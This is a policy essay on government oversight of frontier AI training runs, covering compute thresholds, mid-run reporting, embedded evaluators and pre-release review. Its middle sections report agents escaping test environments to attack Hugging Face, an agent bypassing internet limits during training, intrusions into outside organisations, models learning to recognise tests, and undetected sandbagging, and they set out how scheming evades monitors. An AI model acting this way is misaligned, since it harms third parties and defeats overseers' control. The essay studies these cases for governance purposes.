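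Epoch concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. OpenAI could have applied GPT-5's new methods to the larger model, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from rivals. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Epoch's Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

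The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the stronger model. The blogger tmychow puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, which would be about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned of this problem earlier that year. Regulators could track large pretraining runs because the runs need scarce chips and a great deal of power. The scaling laws, which relate compute and data to training loss, let officials predict roughly what kind of advance a run would produce. Few companies could afford such runs, so officials knew whom to watch. If progress comes from other sources, officials can no longer predict the result from the size of a run. More companies might also reach what Caputo calls the "pretraining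 frontier", the highest level that pretraining alone can achieve, and then compete to get beyond it in less predictable ways.

Caputo made the argument conditional on pretraining reaching its limits, and tmychow doubts that it has. tmychow extrapolated from the scores of eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes, which Meta released within eight months in 2024, and found that GPT-4.5 performed about as well as its size predicted, or better. On this account, pretraining still worked, and developers kept most models smaller because they could get better results more cheaply in other ways. If so, the scaling laws still hold, but that doesn't help a regulator much, since a run's size may predict the pretrained model's performance well and the finished product's badly.

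The size of a training run could become more informative again. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon rival pretraining in cost. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. GPT-5 would be far above that threshold, but so would many less capable models, and officials would have to read reports on all of them.

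### Watching models in use

A training report cannot show how people will later run the model. Ansari notes that the EU threshold and the revoked US threshold both leave out compute used at run time, and lists twenty mechanisms that governments could use to address this. They fall into three groups: monitoring use, verifying what is running, and enforcing limits.

Such a system would have to cover more people than a training rule does. Ansari distinguishes the developer, the deployer who serves the model to customers, the user, and the person who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. A deployer might lie about which model it is running. A user might spread suspicious requests over many accounts or trick the model with hidden instructions. A fine-tuner might undo the model's safety training. Officials or providers would therefore need to know who the customers are, which model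 is answering them, and whether anybody has altered it.

Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty mechanisms as "currently deployable", meaning that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology. That is weak evidence that they would stop a determined opponent, and Ansari finds none of them adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are also partly subjective, since a second person who re-rated seven of the mechanisms agreed with Ansari on five. The ratings apply to commercial services, so the mechanisms would largely not work on a model running on somebody's own computer.

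Checking individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking a training run does. Caputo describes a cruder alternative, in which cloud companies would report customers whose compute for running a model exceeded the compute used to train it by some margin. For GPT-5, the threshold would be above 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or about three times the compute used to train GPT-4. Few attackers would need nearly that much. Caputo acknowledges that dangerous use might not require enough compute to stand out from safe use.

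### Post-training has checkpoints too

Developers do much of the later work themselves, and the objection is weaker for that part. They save checkpoints during post-training, as they do during pretraining, and these are easier to test than a half-pretrained model because they can already follow instructions.

Progress may also be easier to predict. OpenAI published a curve of scores on a version of AIME, a school maths competition, from the training of o1 and then o3. According to Ord, the score rose from about 26 to 88 percent as the compute for reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. Officials who saw the score a tenth of the way through a steady run, with one tenfold increase left, could expect roughly 15 more points by the end. A curve averaged over many maths problems could still hide a sudden dangerous skill. As far as Ord knows, OpenAI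 has not published such curves for other tests.

Some of these runs should be long enough to report on. xAI published a chart in July 2025 suggesting it had used about as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. If the chart counts operations, reinforcement learning would take about twice as long as pretraining on the same chips, given the efficiency figures that Denain and Wu assume. Further gains will probably need large runs too. Once the two stages use equal compute, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by ten multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord therefore thinks the gains that require little additional compute are nearly exhausted.

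Other runs are much too short for the hypothetical government to finish its response before they end, even if it received a full report on the first day. Google's fine-tuning of Minerva took 29 days on 1,024 chips, and fine-tuning Orca took 200 hours, a little over eight days, on 20 chips.

Post-training also happens often. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and Ord infers that each used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before. The launches of o3 and GPT-5 were 113 days apart, and a two-week filing followed by a 38-day response would take up nearly half of that time. Pathways AI describes a hypothetical future model that learns from its work and whose developer updates the weights every night. Such a model would have no separate run to report on, so officials would need reports at regular intervals or whenever test results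 changed.

A legal duty needs a rule for which runs it covers. A rule covering any fine-tuning that used more than 1 percent of the original training compute would catch Minerva, at 10 percent, and Orca, at 2.5 percent, but miss Toolformer, WebGPT and InstructGPT. Compute is a poor trigger because some of the largest gains in Davidson's table took almost no compute. Test results would work better, as long as the developer has to run the tests before giving a model new tools or a new way of reasoning.

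Davidson and colleagues, like Hastings-Woodhouse, want a buffer below the hazardous level. Epoch's estimate gives a rough idea of how wide it should be. If reasoning training and longer thinking improve a model as much as ten times the pretraining compute would, a developer could judge a checkpoint at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP as though it had used 5 × 10²⁶. The warning would come earlier, but there would be more false alarms, especially for skills that reasoning hardly improves.

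### The same weights, different danger

A finished model's danger also depends on who can use it and what safeguards restrict them. A report on the training behind Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, would have shown officials what the model could do, but not how soon someone would bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

The same problem arises with tools. Davidson and colleagues give the example of connecting a model to robots that synthesise chemicals. The customer decides whether to do that, possibly months after training. During the run, the developer can tell officials whom it plans to serve, but it can change those plans within a day, and someone who steals the model won't follow them.

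A training report can still give officials an estimate close to the worst case. Because UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards off, its results show what an attacker could do after getting past them. Developers could test checkpoints the same way. The estimate would hold only for the tools and run-time budget used in the test, so an attacker with better tools could exceed it.

### What a wider reporting duty would catch

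The next table assumes that developers must report test results throughout pretraining and post-training, a duty that goes further than SB 53 or the FRONTIER bill.

| Source of added danger | Would the duty catch it? |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning by the developer | Yes, if the run lasts long enough for officials to respond |
| Prompts and tools | Yes for those the developer tests, no for those customers add later |
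| Longer reasoning | Partly, if developers report scores at several run-time budgets |
| Many agents together | Only if the developer tests groups of agents |
| Fine-tuning by others | Not directly, though a developer could fine-tune a checkpoint itself to see what is possible |
| Distillation by others | No, but a report on the original model gives early notice |
| Wider access or failed safeguards | No |

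Testing more of these possibilities takes time that officials may not have. Testers can spread separate problems over many chips, but the steps in a single chain of reasoning have to run in order. At a hundred times the usual length, an answer that normally takes a minute would take an hour and forty minutes, and an agent's task that normally takes a day would take 100 days, longer than most frontier pretraining runs. For the longest tasks, testers would have to either extrapolate from smaller budgets or wait for results until after the model was finished.

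## Can danger arise, or be visible, only while training is under way?

If much of a model's danger comes from what happens after pretraining, officials might prefer to wait and test the finished model. But a model could do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, and it could show signs of danger halfway through training that are no longer visible at the end.

### Danger before release

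METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that a powerful model can harm the public before anybody outside the company has used it. This differs from cars, toys and medical devices, which companies test before selling because the main risk is to the buyer. Thieves could steal the model's weights, or an employee could misuse it. The model could also pursue goals its developer didn't intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside machines. METR thinks this could happen even during training. Like Barnett, it considers training harder to undo than release, because somebody could still steal the weights after a run is stopped.

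METR wants developers to forecast their next model's abilities, to test for dangerous abilities before staff start using a model widely, and to secure their weights before building more powerful models. It still thinks pre-release tests are probably necessary, mainly to guard against misuse by customers.

Most of this supports testing earlier, not reporting from the middle of a run. A test just before staff begin to use a model would come early enough to prevent most internal misuse, though not theft. Only the possibility that the model itself misbehaves is a clear reason to monitor the training run itself. That risk is small during pretraining, when the model predicts text and takes no actions. The model has more opportunity to do something its developer didn't intend during reinforcement learning, when many copies of it work through tasks, often with tools, and when testers give checkpoints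 similar tasks.

### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI disclosed three cases of this kind in 2026. The best documented is the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged there were warning signs in May. Most of the other dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

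| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's teams see agents act unexpectedly and leave their test environments |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |
| November | California sues OpenAI |

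Hugging Face told the public about the break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were behind it. A legal deadline that runs from the developer's discovery would have started only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI's monitors, which read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on the tests involved.

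A report on the signs seen in May could have arrived in time. If OpenAI had sent one within 72 hours, the reporting deadline in New York's RAISE Act, a government would have had it between 4 May and 3 June, 38 to 68 days before the attack. The hypothetical government needs 38 days to halt a run. It would have needed much less time to ask OpenAI to tighten its test environments and switch on the missing monitors, and those changes might have been enough.

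But officials would have had to recognise that these signs mattered. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general counts the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI. A government that received dozens of such reports in a year could easily have put this one aside.

Even after the attack, the incident was hard to interpret. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They had 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to review, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000. They couldn't question the model involved, and they estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10 percent of the activity of the agents under investigation. They looked mostly at 7 to 13 July,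 so their findings are little evidence of what OpenAI could have learned in May.

The incident of 20 September happened during a training run. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and within five days had published an account and paused other work on its most capable models. Under a 72-hour rule, officials would have heard by about 23 September if OpenAI noticed the incident the same day. California's SB 53 wouldn't have required a report, since nobody was hurt, but the FRONTIER bill might have. Any report would have reached officials after OpenAI had stopped the run, and its main use would have been to let them question the company about when it was safe to restart.

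The third model, trained to work on long tasks, had got further than the first two, as OpenAI had already given it to some of its staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that this limited use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the training and added monitoring.

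Scores from the middle of that run would probably have misled officials, since the tests that missed the failures would have given them clean results. SB 53's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use would have misled them too if the company had written them before the failures appeared. A duty to report the failures would have worked better, because officials would have learned of them before any customer had the model.

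Other companies have had similar problems. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's models intruded into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, and that the company at first failed to detect this. They also cite a report in August that a Meta model had compromised another company's systems during testing. All these cases involved agents in testing, reinforcement learning or internal use, so a reporting duty that ended with pretraining would have missed them.

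Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. This is clearly true of the attack itself. But a test of the finished model might have revealed the tendency behind the attack, unless further training had hidden it.

### Why an earlier checkpoint might reveal more

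Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, developed this idea in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). Its main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend and deliberately hides its aims or abilities. According to Apollo, a scheming model can escape detection only if two conditions hold:

- It is competently covert, meaning that it doesn't visibly misbehave while its developer can still catch it.
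- Its reasoning is obscure, meaning that people can't understand it well enough to predict what the model would do in other situations.

Testers can catch a careless model misbehaving, and they can find a careful model's plan if its reasoning is readable. Testers who see only the finished model can do neither if it is careful and its reasoning is unreadable. An earlier checkpoint helps if, at that stage, the model was still careless or still wrote down its reasoning plainly.

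One way training could make a model's aims harder to see is by teaching it to recognise tests. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during reinforcement learning. It may have recognised tests more often without writing so. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that some models use such knowledge to underperform on ability tests or appear more cooperative than they are. An early checkpoint that hasn't learned to do this should give more accurate results.

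Developers can also hide a model's aims by accident. Engineers who see alarming reasoning during training might respond by adding examples in which the reasoning looks harmless. Doing this once may be sensible, but Apollo warns that doing it often enough becomes hard to distinguish from directly training the model to keep its reasoning looking harmless. Anthropic has reported a more direct error, in which the rewards in 8 percent of its reinforcement learning episodes depended partly on the model's private reasoning.

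### When the argument fails

Apollo considers it likely that scheming is much easier to detect during training, but says it is "very uncertain" about this. It also says nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in ordinary use, so nobody has been able to check whether the signs fade. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the answer.

The argument holds only if scheming becomes visible during training and then becomes hidden. If testers can still see it in the finished model, they don't need earlier checkpoints, though without them they will find it later. If it is never visible, checkpoints don't help. A model might learn to hide its aims before it shows any worth hiding, and newer models are better at controlling what they write. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform on tests without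 being caught by monitors built to detect this.

Some early signs may also be false alarms. Apollo thinks a rise and later fall in ordinary faults, such as ignoring instructions, is weaker evidence of scheming than signs that a model is seeking power or gaming its training. A government that received every checkpoint score would see many such faults, most of which the developer would later fix as routine.

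Tests of a checkpoint can also miss a serious problem. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model it calls "Hacker-Opus", yet the checkpoint was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Since the tests missed tendencies that were fairly easy to bring out, a clean result from the middle of a run isn't strong evidence of safety.

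The argument also applies to a model's aims rather than its abilities. Abilities are easier to test in a finished model, so a government worried mainly about customers building weapons would gain much less from Apollo's proposal than one worried about the model's own conduct.

### Three levels of access

Apollo proposes that outsiders start with the access that exposes the fewest company secrets.

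In a checkpoint evaluation, evaluators test intermediate versions of the model without seeing how the developer trained it. In the simplest form, the evaluator sends its tests to the developer, which runs them and returns the transcripts. Apollo prefers to query the checkpoints directly so it can follow up on anything odd, but it thinks developers should start with the simpler form right away.

A data inspection covers the examples, tasks and rewards used in training. It can show whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people, which a checkpoint evaluation can't. In an early trial, the developer could pick two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and disclose only the training data used between them.

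In a process review, the developer gives outsiders a record of what it saw during the run and how it responded. The record would show, for example, whether engineers had repeatedly cleaned up a model's reasoning.

Assessors can do this work while training continues, so it needn't delay a release. UK AISI has suggested a related trigger, which is to test a model during training if it overtakes the previous best model on general benchmarks. Apollo also suggests starting with older runs, whose secrets matter less to the developer, and not tying the work to release dates at first. That would be a good way to develop the methods, but it would give a government no warning about the run in progress.

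### What embedded evaluators would do

The most complete design for outside access is in a paper by Charnock and colleagues, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published on 21 September. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access to systems, documents and staff as employees who do similar work. At a minimum, the evaluators would check whether the company monitors its own agents properly, whether it restricts what they can do, and whether the models behave as intended throughout their life cycle.

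The design builds on two short visits in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's agent monitoring. METR found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. The second visit was the six-day investigation at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay in the company continuously, because its systems change too quickly for findings from occasional visits to stay valid. Evaluators could also check whether warnings from training reach human reviewers in time to affect the run, which would have been useful in May.

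Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could remove sensitive details, but not findings just because it disliked them. Evaluators would take serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, and from there to the board or a similar oversight body. The initial recommendations don't include going to a government. Charnock and colleagues want to allow that once the practice is better established, but only for particularly serious or unresolved concerns that the company's own oversight has failed to address.

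### OpenAI's November pilots

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators ongoing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like" access soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will carry out the first assessments. Zvi quotes many of their terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will see | Length |
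|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models would covertly work against their developer, and whether anybody would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, flagged behaviour | Four months, with six people |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | Internal models and systems | Not specified |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints and transcripts, monitoring records | Not specified |
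| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own post-training tests are good enough | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Six weeks |

These assessments examine training much more closely than a test just before release does. The work by Apollo, Goodfire and METR is probably the most useful for a government that wants to know what training does to a model. But if the run METR chose has already ended, its findings could only affect later runs.

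NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilots much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Zvi points out that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's Slack messages, and that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, and may talk only to employees OpenAI selects.

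Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, arguing that an assessment isn't independent if the company has the final say on much of what assessors can investigate. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) METR's case seems more mixed, because OpenAI accepted a narrower scope than METR had proposed in October, but METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI also agreed not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms should at least let readers see what the assessors couldn't investigate.

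OpenAI says the pilots support its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary AI safety agreement that six companies signed in September, but the pilots don't give officials a report of their own. Apollo will publish two reports, while Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Zvi, and those are the models officials would otherwise know least about. Officials will normally learn what the assessors found when the public does, unless OpenAI or an assessor tells them sooner.

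### Quarterly reports and 100-day runs

Evaluators who watch a run continuously are useful to a government only if their findings reach it quickly. If an embedded evaluator discovers a serious problem on day 45 of a 100-day run and tells the hypothetical government that day, 55 days remain, and the government needs 38 of them.

If the finding waits for the next quarterly report, which could come out on any day of the following three months, the report has about a 60 percent chance of coming out before the run ends and about a 19 percent chance of leaving the 38 days the government needs. In a 30-day reinforcement learning run, even a problem found on the first day would reach officials before the run ends only about one time in three, and never with enough time to respond.

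Apollo's pilot has the same problem. It began in mid-November and lasts four months, so a 90-day run that started on the same day would end about a month before the pilot. The report on training incentives, the part of the pilot most relevant to a run in progress, could help only if Apollo published it well before the run ended.

Charnock and colleagues chose a quarterly schedule partly to match SB 53's summaries, and such reports can still show whether a company keeps its promises. Their escalation route would be faster for urgent warnings, although it goes through the company first. If the senior employee and then the board each took a week, the government would hear with 41 of the 55 days left. That would be barely enough, and another week of discussion inside the company would use up the margin.

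The paper's comparisons with other industries suggest a faster route for warnings to reach government. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, and federal examiners are continuously present at the largest banks. They work for the government, so it doesn't have to wait for a company's board to pass on their findings. An AI evaluator employed by a private organisation could do something similar if the agreement let it report serious findings directly to officials. Charnock and colleagues think developers may be less willing to accept evaluators on those terms, and that such a route will be hard to set up while the arrangements remain voluntary.

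## Would notice of a planned run, or a test before release, tell a government more?

A government that can't get timely findings during a run has two simpler options. It can ask developers to announce their runs in advance, which leaves the most time to act but gives officials only the developer's plans. Or it can test the finished model before release, which gives the best evidence but leaves the least time to use it.

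### What a company could disclose before a run

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "before and during training" where appropriate. They also promised to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details that they couldn't safely publish. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, lists eight kinds of information that companies could share before a run begins, and weighs the benefit of sharing most of them against what sharing would reveal.

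| Information | What officials could do with it | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Reserve staff and computers for testing | The likely release date |
| Expected training compute | See whether the run will cross a legal threshold | Costs and likely performance |
| Description of the pretraining data | Look for biological data and for protection against planted data | Valuable sources, or copyrighted material |
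| Expected capability, and how close it comes to a risk threshold | Prepare for particular dangers | Likely performance |
| Plan for monitoring the model during training | Check that the developer would notice a surprise | Possible security weaknesses |
| Location, owner, power source and size of the cluster | Rule out secret runs and help defend the site | Costs, and a target for attackers |
| Physical, staff and computer security | See whether the company needs help | Weaknesses that attackers could use |
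| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Check later whether the company kept its word | Probably little |

Companies already hold all of this information, since they can't plan a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars without it. Belfield therefore thinks the paperwork would cost them little. Secrecy is a bigger problem, and his answer is to tell the public less than the government. For example, a company could announce that its security meets its own commitments, and tell officials privately which of RAND's five security levels it has reached. (RAND is an American research organisation, and its top level is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.)

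Some of these secrets also matter less than companies might think. Belfield argues that a cluster drawing a gigawatt makes economic sense only for a frontier training run, so anyone who can see it can guess its purpose. Satellite pictures often show its gas turbines or its connection to a nearby power plant. Release dates stop being sensitive once the model is out. Lists of data sources or security weaknesses stay sensitive for much longer, so a government would have to protect those parts of a notice best.

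### What notice would let officials do

The clearest benefit of notice is time to prepare. UK AISI took five months to build its Zero Energy simulation, so a government that wants a new test ready for a model must begin well before the model exists. If the notice includes an end date, evaluators know when they will be needed. National cyber agencies also have time to help protect the cluster. Belfield would extend the warning to police forces, schools and job centres, which would have to deal with some of the effects of a release.

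Officials could also check the parts of a notice against each other. Suppose a company announces a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that will last 100 days, which requires about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If each chip peaks at 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice runs at the 15 to 35 percent of peak that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, the company needs between 165,000 and 390,000 chips. If the notice names a cluster of 50,000, the run would take at least 330 days, and officials would know that some part of the notice was wrong.

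That check works because dates, compute and chips are linked by arithmetic. Belfield would also compare expected capability, since scaling laws relate it to compute and data, but this link is looser. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 and did better at many tasks, so officials comparing accurate notices for the two would have worried more about the weaker model. Belfield's earlier paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), concedes that its proposals would be much less compelling if, in the future, scaling laws began to fail or algorithms improved a great deal.

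Belfield doesn't claim that notice is enough. He writes that nobody can predict capabilities perfectly from compute, data and duration, and that surprises happen during training. His list therefore includes the company's plan for monitoring the run. Officials can use the plan to judge whether the developer is likely to notice a surprise, but they will hear about one only if another rule requires the developer to report it.

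He also expects notice to prevent overreaction. A government that first hears of a powerful model from a company's blog post may rush to clamp down too hard. LawAI, a legal research organisation, criticises the US government for responding this way in 2026, using legal powers that weren't designed for frontier AI. The June order against Anthropic matches this pattern, but notice of the run wouldn't have prevented it, because the jailbreak that surprised officials was found after the launch.

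### The American reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly had a duty of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to set up a reporting scheme by 28 January 2024. Shortly before the deadline, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the department would use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies would have to tell the government every time they trained a new large language model above the threshold and share their safety test results. The order also covered the amount of compute and who owned the training data.

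Raimondo didn't say what the government would do with the information. The order created a duty to report but no power to stop a run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* groups the requirements of that period into four: notice of frontier runs, information about security, reports on large data centres and on big computing jobs for foreign customers, and safety test results. Belfield quotes the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which explained in 2024 that it wanted the security information because the government couldn't rely on a model without knowing that it could withstand attack.

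Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had already pointed out that a model could be dangerous without reaching the threshold.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so companies could have reported under it for about a year at most. Grok 3, the only model in Epoch's table large enough to count, must have started training while it was in force, but one run is not enough to show whether notice helps officials.

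Belfield had hoped the duty to give notice would grow to include a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators submit. To check that nobody was training in secret, auditors could send a calculation to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip busy with an undeclared run would answer too late, but the auditors would learn nothing about the content of its work. Regulators would stop runs that broke the rules, and a developer that refused to take part wouldn't be allowed to accumulate advanced chips. These checks would make a notice much more reliable than the developer's word alone, but Belfield says the whole programme would take years to build.

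No American rule now requires notice before a run. The EU's two-week filing duty comes closest, because it can apply before training begins.

### The American review before release

The current American system looks at the other end of a model's development. Its basis is President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text. It has three main steps:

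1. Agencies develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners, and help it choose who those partners will be.

The 30 days come before release to partners, which may be well before the public gets the model. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. If the order had applied and Anthropic had given the full 30 days, officials would have had the model from 8 March, 12 days after the company's own staff.

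The order also lets developers ask whether a model "under development" would be covered. A company could use this to show officials a checkpoint in the middle of a run, but it is not required to.

The designation covers only cyberattacks, so a model that was much better at helping someone make a biological weapon, but no better at hacking, could fall outside it. Agencies could still test such a model by agreement with its developer.

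Little else about the review framework is public. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way, and that firms left out of an August White House briefing on it could struggle to decide whether to take part. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, and that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could matter a great deal for safety testing, because UK AISI has about eight times the American centre's budget.

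Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three unnamed sources, that the review covers only closed models, which run on their developers' own systems, and exempts open-source ones. According to the same sources, new models are hosted in secure environments, and the companies' staff can make only limited use of them during the 30 days. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting concentrates on the most capable American products. If the limit on staff use is real, it would reduce the risk that a model does harm inside the company while officials are testing it. But the report of that limit is third-hand, and the scheme is voluntary.

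Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part, as CBS News points out. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the review of GPT-6 Astra "productive", but outsiders can't tell from that what the testers found.

Semafor's article defends the secrecy by arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the review is really meant to give the government a head start on what is coming. A country that is learning new ways to attack and defend computer systems would want to keep that knowledge to itself. This is a fair reason to hide the tests, but a weaker one for hiding which models they apply to. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares the review with export controls, whose thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, have been public for decades while the government's assessment methods have stayed classified.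 With a published threshold, a company that missed the briefing would also know whether the government expects to hear from it.

The agreement that six companies signed at the White House in September covers training. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a promise to monitor models during training and deployment for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, with an internal team to check that the monitoring works. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines that the two sides set on 3 December. The companies are to form that team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum standards for their controls, and a committee of each board is to meet to review compliance. Meeting these deadlines should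 give each company staff who notice trouble during a run, but the deadlines don't require anyone to tell the government.

### When testers run out of time

Testing a finished model is useful only if testers have enough time with it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some outside testers were getting days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get. Testers often share one connection to the model, which limits how many requests they can send, so they can't run large tests before the launch. Models have also learned to recognise tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short windows and limited access to companies letting testers in voluntarily, which means testers have to "stay on their good side".

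Thirty days would be much better than that. The hypothetical government takes 10 days to interpret results and 14 to decide, which leaves six days before release. Asking a company to postpone a launch takes much less time than halting a run, so officials could just about act in time if the tests took no more than a few days. The tests would almost certainly take longer, since in June Commerce and Anthropic needed about two weeks to analyse one jailbreak in a model that both already knew.

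The rules must also cover what happens if the review period ends before the tests are finished. Under the June order, the developer can release the model, since the review is voluntary. The government could still try to stop the release with export controls, as it did with Fable 5. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law published on the same day as the order, would make testing by CAISI compulsory for the most capable models. But CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

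Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that testers are most likely to miss that deadline when they are overloaded, for example because several companies are launching at once. So the requirement is weakest when officials know least about the models coming out. A developer expecting a bad result would also have a reason to submit its model at a busy time. Khan suggests giving the centre a time-limited extension when it misses the deadline, or enough money to keep pace with every release.

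OpenAI's reason for the rule is that a slow agency shouldn't be able to delay a product indefinitely. An extension with a fixed end would meet that concern fairly well. Khan also sees some value in the design, because it keeps a single government censor from blocking a company from reaching its customers. Her main worry is catastrophe. The proposal would leave developers liable for severe harm, but a court case can't undo the release of a biological weapon.

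OpenAI also says in its proposal that tests triggered by a release may not give governments enough visibility into how capabilities are changing. The proposal would add periodic assessments by certified outsiders, including of models that a company uses only internally. This concession from a developer supports looking at models earlier than the last month before launch.

### The three sources side by side

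| | Planned-run notice | Mid-run reporting | Pre-release testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials learn | Size, dates, data, security, the developer's forecast | What checkpoints can do so far, and incidents | What the finished model can do, and how well its safeguards hold |
| When they learn it | Before training starts | While the weights are still changing | In the last weeks before release, once the weights exist |
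| How reliable it is | Good on size, poor on abilities | A high score is strong evidence, a low score is weak evidence | The best of the three, if testers have time and the model doesn't recognise the tests |
| What it misses | Surprises during training | Gains from later training and tools | Harm inside the company, and what customers add later |
| Cost in secrecy | Release plans, costs, sources of data | Progress on an unreleased model, and perhaps training methods | Access to the complete model |
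| American rule today | None | None for a run that goes smoothly | Voluntary, on unpublished terms |

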